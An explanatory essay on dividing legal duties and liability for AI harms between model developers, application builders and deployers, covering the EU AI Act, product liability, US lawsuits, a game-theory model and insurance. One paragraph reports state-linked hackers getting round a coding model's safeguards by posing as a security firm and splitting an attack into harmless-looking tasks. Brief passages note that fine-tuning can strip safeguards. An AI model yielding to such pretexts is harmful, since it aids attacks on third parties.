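Suppose an employer uses a program to rank job applicants, and it marks down people who took time off to raise children. An application builder made the program using another company's language model. The fault could come from the model developer's training data, the application builder's instructions to the model or the employer's past hiring records. Each company can correct some of these causes but may be unable to see the others. EU law divides the duties between them in advance, while American law mostly divides them after somebody sues.

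### What a developer can do about use

Developers set conditions on the use of their models in contracts with customers. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid customers to automate high-stakes decisions in areas such as jobs, credit and medical care without human review. Anthropic's policy requires a qualified professional to check certain outputs on subjects such as law and health before they reach consumers. A developer can close the account of a customer who breaks these terms, but only if it detects the breach.

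Many developers keep the model on their own computers and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model and receive replies. These developers can then check who their customers are, limit how much they use the model and reserve risky abilities for approved customers, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. Developers can also train the model to refuse some requests no matter who sends them.

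An API lets the developer monitor use as well. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used its coding tool against about 30 organisations. The hackers told the model they worked for a security firm and split the attack into tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic detected the campaign and closed the accounts, but the hackers had already broken into a few of their targets.

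Monitoring is less useful against ordinary errors. An unfair ranking of job applicants can look much like a fair one to someone who sees only the request and the reply. Monitoring is also impossible once customers download the model and run it themselves.

The developer can also give application builders instructions. It might tell them which languages the model handles badly, which tasks it often fails and how long the current version will stay available. This is probably the cheapest measure, but it works only if application builders act on the instructions.

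### What only the application builder can do

The application builder decides what the product is for. It can limit the questions the product accepts, supply checked documents for the model to use, and test the product on the kind of people it will affect. Engler (2022), in *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move*, argues that designing the original model well cannot guarantee that every application is safe and fair. Good model design also cannot settle whether anyone should build a particular application at all.

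Mozilla (2022), which makes the Firefox browser, gave a hypothetical example in a paper on the AI Act. A company fine-tunes a general-purpose model on writing samples from earlier job applicants, then uses it to summarise samples from new ones. The company can test the summaries under realistic conditions and make sure people oversee the process, but it cannot inspect the original training data or document the model's design. The model's developer can do both, but has never seen the fine-tuning data and probably does not know exactly how the company uses the model. Mozilla concluded that each duty should fall on the company best placed to carry it out.

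Engler would rather the application builder get everything it needs to take full responsibility. A developer that wanted to sell a model for hiring, medicine, education or finance would have to hand over the model itself, with documentation of its data and training. The application builder could then examine and alter the model, and test it without paying for every request.

This would give applicants and patients one company that is clearly accountable. However, many application builders would lack the skill to examine a large model, and the developer could no longer monitor its use or withdraw it. Engler accepts that the proposal does not address malicious uses such as fake pornography and disinformation, and probably makes them slightly worse.

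Some safeguards have little to do with AI. Wang and colleagues recommend that regulators look at the whole "risk chain" of a use and strengthen other constraints that limit harm. For example, a bank worried about fraudulent instructions to its AI assistant could require a second employee to approve large payments, a rule that only the bank, as the deployer, can introduce.

### What EU law makes developers tell application builders

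The AI Act requires developers to share information about their models, but not to hand over the models themselves. According to the European Commission, the documentation that Article 53 requires for application builders covers the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policy, technical specifications and how to integrate it. It also covers the type and origin of the training data and how the developer selected that data. Developers must provide this documentation without waiting for a request.

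The documentation must help application builders understand what the model can and cannot do, but it describes the model in general. Even if it includes a warning that the model sometimes leaves out facts, a recruiter's supplier still has to measure how often the model leaves out a qualification.

For high-risk systems, the European Commission's *Article 25*, the current text of the Act's rules on the chain of suppliers, requires a written agreement between the provider and any company that supplies a model for the system. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The AI Office may publish voluntary template terms, which could help small application builders with little bargaining power against large developers. These duties begin with the other high-risk rules, in December 2027 at the earliest.

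### When another company takes over the provider's duties

Under Article 25, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

- It puts its own name or trademark on an existing high-risk system.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system.
- It changes the intended purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk.

The original provider then no longer counts as the provider of that system, but it has to help the new provider. The Digital Omnibus of July 2026 specified that this help includes technical documentation, information on known limitations and ways the system fails, and access for testing.

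*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) applies these rules to recruitment. The paper was written for a research project that had support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft. In its example, a company licenses a general-purpose chat system and builds a tool that sends it a job description and a batch of CVs and returns a ranked shortlist. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even though it has not changed the model, because it has given the system a high-risk purpose.

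A second company gives all its staff the same chat system as a general assistant. Its recruiters still rank candidates themselves but use the assistant to summarise CVs or compare candidates' skills. Schnurr thinks it is unclear whether this company has become a provider, and warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users into providers.

Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, set a low threshold for becoming a provider. They argue that a company immediately becomes one if its human resources department runs a few candidates through ChatGPT for initial screening, even if somebody checks the result by hand. The two views can be reconciled, because screening is closer to a decision than summarising is. But a summary that omits a candidate's best qualification can also keep that person from getting an interview.

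AI agents make responsibility harder to assign. An agent with access to a company's files might sort job applicants as one step in a larger task, even though nobody asked it to. Schnurr points out that Article 25 is poorly suited to systems whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour, because it relies on somebody having chosen the purpose.

A separate test applies to companies that modify a general-purpose model. The European Commission's guidelines, as quoted by PYMNTS, treat such a company as the provider of the new model only if the change significantly affects the model's "generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". In practice, the Commission checks whether the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

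Few companies will come close to the threshold. The 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so a third is 2.1 × 10^24. By the same formula, a company would have to train the model on another 5 trillion tokens to reach that figure. Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens, a large collection of company documents, would use less than 0.001 per cent of the original computation. A company that passed the threshold would only have to document its own changes and the new training data.

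Hacker and Holweg object that the amount of computation is a poor measure of the added risk. A small amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards or change its behaviour in unexpected ways. For example, someone could fine-tune a powerful model on hate speech without becoming its provider or operating a high-risk system. Standing instructions and added databases use no training computation. Hacker and Holweg would keep the one-third threshold but also make a company a provider if a structured review of what could go wrong revealed a major new risk.

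Their test would catch more of the dangerous modifications, but every company that adapted a model would have to do the review. The Commission's test spares companies this work but leaves most of the risk from small modifications to the high-risk rules and liability law, neither of which stops someone from releasing a hate-speech bot.

### Whether developers can exclude risky uses

Mozilla objected early on to rules based on intended purpose. Under the Council's 2022 draft of the AI Act, a developer could have avoided responsibility by excluding high-risk uses in its instructions. For example, it could have sold its model to everyone, written "not for recruitment" in the manual, and left a small application builder with duties that only the developer could perform.

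The final Act largely closes this loophole for models. The duties in Article 53 apply whatever uses the developer excludes, so a developer that bans the use of its model for recruitment must still give documentation to application builders. A developer can avoid the model duties by explicitly excluding distribution in the EU, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, but it then gives up that market.

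Providers of finished systems such as chatbots can still avoid some responsibility for high-risk uses. Article 25 exempts the original provider from helping a new provider if it has "clearly specified" that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A company that does so anyway takes on the provider's duties and has no right to the original provider's help under that rule.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, cover companies whose documents present a system as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions" without consistently excluding high-risk uses, in a passage quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The system's intended purpose would then include those uses, according to *Guidelines on how to comply with high risk AI finally published*, a summary by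 the law firm Slaughter and May. An exclusion in the terms of service might not be enough to prevent this. For example, a company that advertised its assistant to recruiters could not exclude recruitment in the small print.

The draft also gives sellers of general assistants a strong reason to exclude high-risk uses in every document they publish. A consistent exclusion protects job applicants if the seller enforces it, for instance by closing the accounts of customers who break it. If the seller doesn't enforce it, applicants may be worse off than if the seller had permitted the use and helped the employer comply. Mozilla's objection therefore still applies to a company that writes a careful exclusion but does not enforce it.

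### A model of shared safety work

Even if the law assigns every duty clearly, a duty on one company can change how much work the other does. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models this as a game between a developer and an application builder.

A regulator first announces the minimum level of safety that each company must reach. The developer then raises the model's safety from zero to β0. The application builder raises it further, to β1, and the two companies share the revenue, which grows with the final level of safety. Each pays for its own work:

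Developer's payoff = δ × r × β1 − c0 × β0²

Application builder's payoff = (1 − δ) × r × β1 − c1 × (β1 − β0)²

The revenue from each unit of safety is r, and δ is the developer's share of that revenue. The developer's cost of safety work depends on c0, and the application builder's depends on c1. Cost rises with the square of the safety improvement, so doubling the improvement quadruples the cost. Either company can withdraw if it would lose money, and then neither earns anything.

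Let r, c0 and c1 all equal 1, and let the companies split the revenue equally (δ = 0.5). Without a rule, the application builder receives 0.5 for each unit of safety it adds. It stops after adding 0.25 because any further improvement would cost it more than it brings in. For the same reason, the developer also adds 0.25. Final safety is 0.50, and each company earns 0.5 × 0.50 − 0.25² = 0.1875.

Now suppose the law requires the application builder to deliver safety of at least 0.49, slightly less than the market already provides. The developer can stop its safety work, because the application builder has to reach 0.49 anyway. The application builder still makes a profit of 0.5 × 0.49 − 0.49² = 0.0049, so it stays in business. The developer earns 0.245, more than before, and final safety falls to 0.49.

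A lower minimum can reduce safety further. With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 that applies only to the application builder leads the developer to stop work, and safety falls to that minimum. If the minimum is below 0.375, the developer earns more by carrying on as before.

The table applies the formulas to several rules, always with an equal split.

| Minimum safety required | Developer's contribution | Final safety | Developer earns | Application builder earns |
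|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.49 from the application builder | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| 1 from the application builder | 0.29 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.5 from the developer | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| 0.5 from the developer and 1 from the application builder | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Safety requirements on both companies double the level of safety and leave both better off. Without these requirements, each company pays the full cost of an improvement but receives only half the revenue, so both invest too little in safety. Each would do more if it were sure the other would too, and the law provides that assurance.

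A strict rule that applies only to the application builder also produces safety of 1, because the developer has to do some of the work to keep the builder, its customer, in business. But the builder makes no profit, so it has little reason to make the product. The danger Laufer and colleagues identify comes from weak rules on uses.

They prove that, however the two companies share the revenue, there is some minimum for the application builder alone that reduces safety. In their own version of the 0.49 example, the companies agree on the split after the regulator announces the rule. The developer gets about 88% of the revenue and still contributes 0.245, but final safety again falls to 0.49. In another example, with one developer and three application builders in different fields, a minimum for the builders alone reduces safety in two of the fields.

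The result depends partly on the basic game's assumption that safety is a single quantity that either company can supply. If only the developer can repair a fault, the application builder cannot make up for the developer's neglect. A rule on how the model is used would then give the developer a reason to repair the fault, since its customer could not sell the product otherwise. The game also assumes perfect enforcement. In reality, an application builder that had to do all the safety work for almost no profit would be tempted to cheat.

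The most important assumption is that buyers pay more for safer products. A rule can reduce safety in this game only if it requires less than the market already provides. When the harm falls on people other than the buyers, as in a cyberattack, buyers may pay nothing extra for safety, and companies may provide very little. Even a modest requirement on the application builder would then improve safety.

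The game therefore gives reason to be wary of sector rules that set a low standard in markets where customers already care about safety, such as software for hospitals. A regulator can avoid the problem by setting a high standard for the model's use or by adding one for its developer. The EU places duties on both the developer and the company that builds on the model, but for most general-purpose models the developer's duties concern information and copyright. Only developers of models with systemic risk have to reduce risks themselves.

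### Foreseeable misuse and component parts

Liability law can apply to a developer even if no AI statute does. Liability is usually limited to foreseeable harm, but this limit does not always protect the developer, because misuse can be foreseeable too. Hacker and Holweg cite a 1995 ruling by an Ohio court that failing to design a product to prevent a foreseeable misuse can be a design defect. A developer that bans a use in its terms has evidently foreseen that use, so the ban may protect the developer less than it hopes.

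American courts also have a rule for companies that supply parts, set out in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute. A supplier is liable if its part is defective and causes the harm, or if it substantially helped design the part into the finished product and the combination made the product defective. A company that sells a defect-free electric motor is not liable just because a customer puts it in a dangerous saw.

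Like a motor, a general-purpose model comes from one supplier and goes into many products. But a motor stays the same once installed, whereas fine-tuning changes a model's weights. Engineers can also test a motor against its rated speed and load. A model has no single job, so it is harder to say when it is defective in itself. A developer that runs the model on its own computers, updates it and advises customers on adapting it may also be taking part in the design of their products.

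Hacker and Holweg suggest that the developer keep a copy of the original model, so that investigators can look for the cause of a harm by giving the same requests to the original and the adapted version. If the original gives dangerous medical advice in 2 of 10,000 tests and the adapted version does so in 60, the adaptation probably caused most of the danger. If both versions fail equally often, the problem was probably already in the original. If both companies contributed, both may be liable for the whole harm.

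The test works only if the developer still has the right version and investigators can recreate the conditions of use. Even when the cause is clear, the test cannot show whether the application builder should have noticed that the original model was unsuitable.

### The leading American cases

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* came closest to testing the rule on component parts. Megan Garcia sued the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024. She also sued Google, alleging that its technology was part of the app. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida allowed most of the case to continue. It treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. It also accepted that Google could be liable as a component maker if Garcia proved her allegations. The parties agreed to settle in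 January 2026, so the court never decided whether the model or the app was defective.

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide blame the design of ChatGPT. OpenAI both developed the model and built the application, so it cannot blame another company. It replied that November that the boy had misused the product, and cited terms that bar minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and forbid users from bypassing its safeguards. This defense raises Mozilla's concern in an American court, namely how far a company's terms can protect it from the consequences of a use it could foresee.

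In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued for defamation after ChatGPT generated text for a journalist falsely stating that the host had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the company had warned users that ChatGPT could make mistakes and the journalist had not believed the claim. The case would have been harder for OpenAI if someone had relied on the false statement and the host had lost work as a result.

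Discrimination law offers another way to hold the software supplier responsible. In *Mobley v. Workday*, the court first allowed a claim against Workday as the employers' agent, then in May 2025 let other applicants aged 40 and over join the age discrimination claim. A company that builds an application may therefore be held responsible for a tool that hundreds of employers use. The case does not settle whether the developer of an underlying model could also be an agent.

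### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

European law deals with the chain more directly. The new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), counts software as a product and applies to products that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the company was careless.

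The maker of a finished product is liable for any defective component it includes. The component's maker is also liable, and the injured person can claim the full amount from either. The company that pays can then try to recover money from the other. A contract between a model developer and an application builder can affect how they share the cost, but it cannot limit what either owes the injured person.

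Courts must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable uses, its instructions and its ability to keep learning after sale. An exclusion in the manual is therefore relevant but not decisive. A developer has a defence if the defect results from the design of the finished product or from the customer's instructions to the developer.

Under the Product Liability Directive, a company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then supplies it to others also becomes a manufacturer. It can escape liability by proving that the defect lies in a part it did not affect. This is easy to apply to a car with new brakes, but fine-tuning can change weights throughout a model, so the company may be unable to identify an unaffected part. Hacker and Holweg want courts to use the AI Act's definition of a substantial modification, so that a company that becomes a provider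 under the Act also becomes a manufacturer under the directive.

The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that the victim did not use only for work, and damage to data that the victim did not use for work. It does not cover discrimination or reputational damage, so a rejected job applicant would have to rely on national law, much of which requires proof of fault. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help with such claims, but withdrew it. Hacker and Holweg think this leaves a significant gap, especially in enforcement.

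### Whether liability rewards disclosure or silence

Liability gives companies a reason to warn users, since a clear warning can prevent harm and, as in the Walters case, help defeat a claim, but it gives them less reason to share internal test results. In an American lawsuit, the claimant can demand relevant documents, and a test that revealed the danger may help prove that the company knew about it and did nothing. A company that fears this may prefer not to run the test. A settlement can also end a case before the public learns what the documents contained.

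Under Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a claimant cannot use a repair made after an accident to prove negligence or a defect. The rule does not generally cover the internal investigation that led to the repair. Extending it to some safety investigations would encourage companies to look for causes, but would also deprive injured people of useful evidence.

The EU directive gives companies less incentive to stay ignorant of defects. A company can defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available. The company's own knowledge is irrelevant, so it gains nothing under this defence by avoiding tests that others could have run. If a claimant presents a plausible case and the company fails to disclose relevant evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect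 or causal link that the claimant shows is likely, if the technology makes proof excessively difficult. The company can try to rebut either presumption.

These rules encourage companies to disclose information to a court after somebody has suffered harm. They do not require a company to warn other customers about a near miss, and the court can keep trade secrets confidential. They also do not encourage disclosure about harms that the directive does not cover, such as discrimination.

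### What insurers ask

Insurance could reward disclosure before any harm occurs. An insurer can ask a company how it tests its AI and charge less if the answers are good. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) find in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that insurers seldom do this yet. Most of the risk from AI agents falls under ordinary policies for cyberattacks, professional errors and general liability, which don't mention the risk or include it in the price. So a careful company pays the same as a careless one and gains nothing by describing its safeguards.

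Insurers also appear to know little about how well their customers manage AI risk. In one survey, nearly half of the underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed it adequately. In another, only one business in five said it had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. Some insurers have responded by excluding AI from their policies. Customers must then pay for any harm themselves, which should make them more careful, but a small application builder might be unable to pay.

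AI is hard to insure because the market is concentrated. Three developers supply the models for more than 80% of deployments, so one fault could cause losses for thousands of application builders at once. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses from such failures for now. Application builders would then be uninsured against the risk they can least control, and would bear the losses unless they could recover them from the developer.

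Trout and colleagues want insurers to test AI systems directly and set prices from the scores, since the technology changes too quickly for past claims to be a good guide. Trout's employer sells AI insurance and would benefit from this market, although the other contributors to Trout's report include academics and staff of Anthropic and OpenAI. Prices based on tests would give application builders a financial reason to demand better information from model developers. The EU's documentation duties only partly provide this information.

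However, insurers normally keep what companies tell them confidential, and they may withhold their claims data from one another. Trout and colleagues propose a shared database of incidents, compulsory disclosure of severe ones and an anonymous channel for voluntary reports. They point to the Closed Claims Project, which pooled data from medical malpractice claims and turned them into advice for doctors. The advice helped to reduce deaths sharply, and insurance became easier to obtain.
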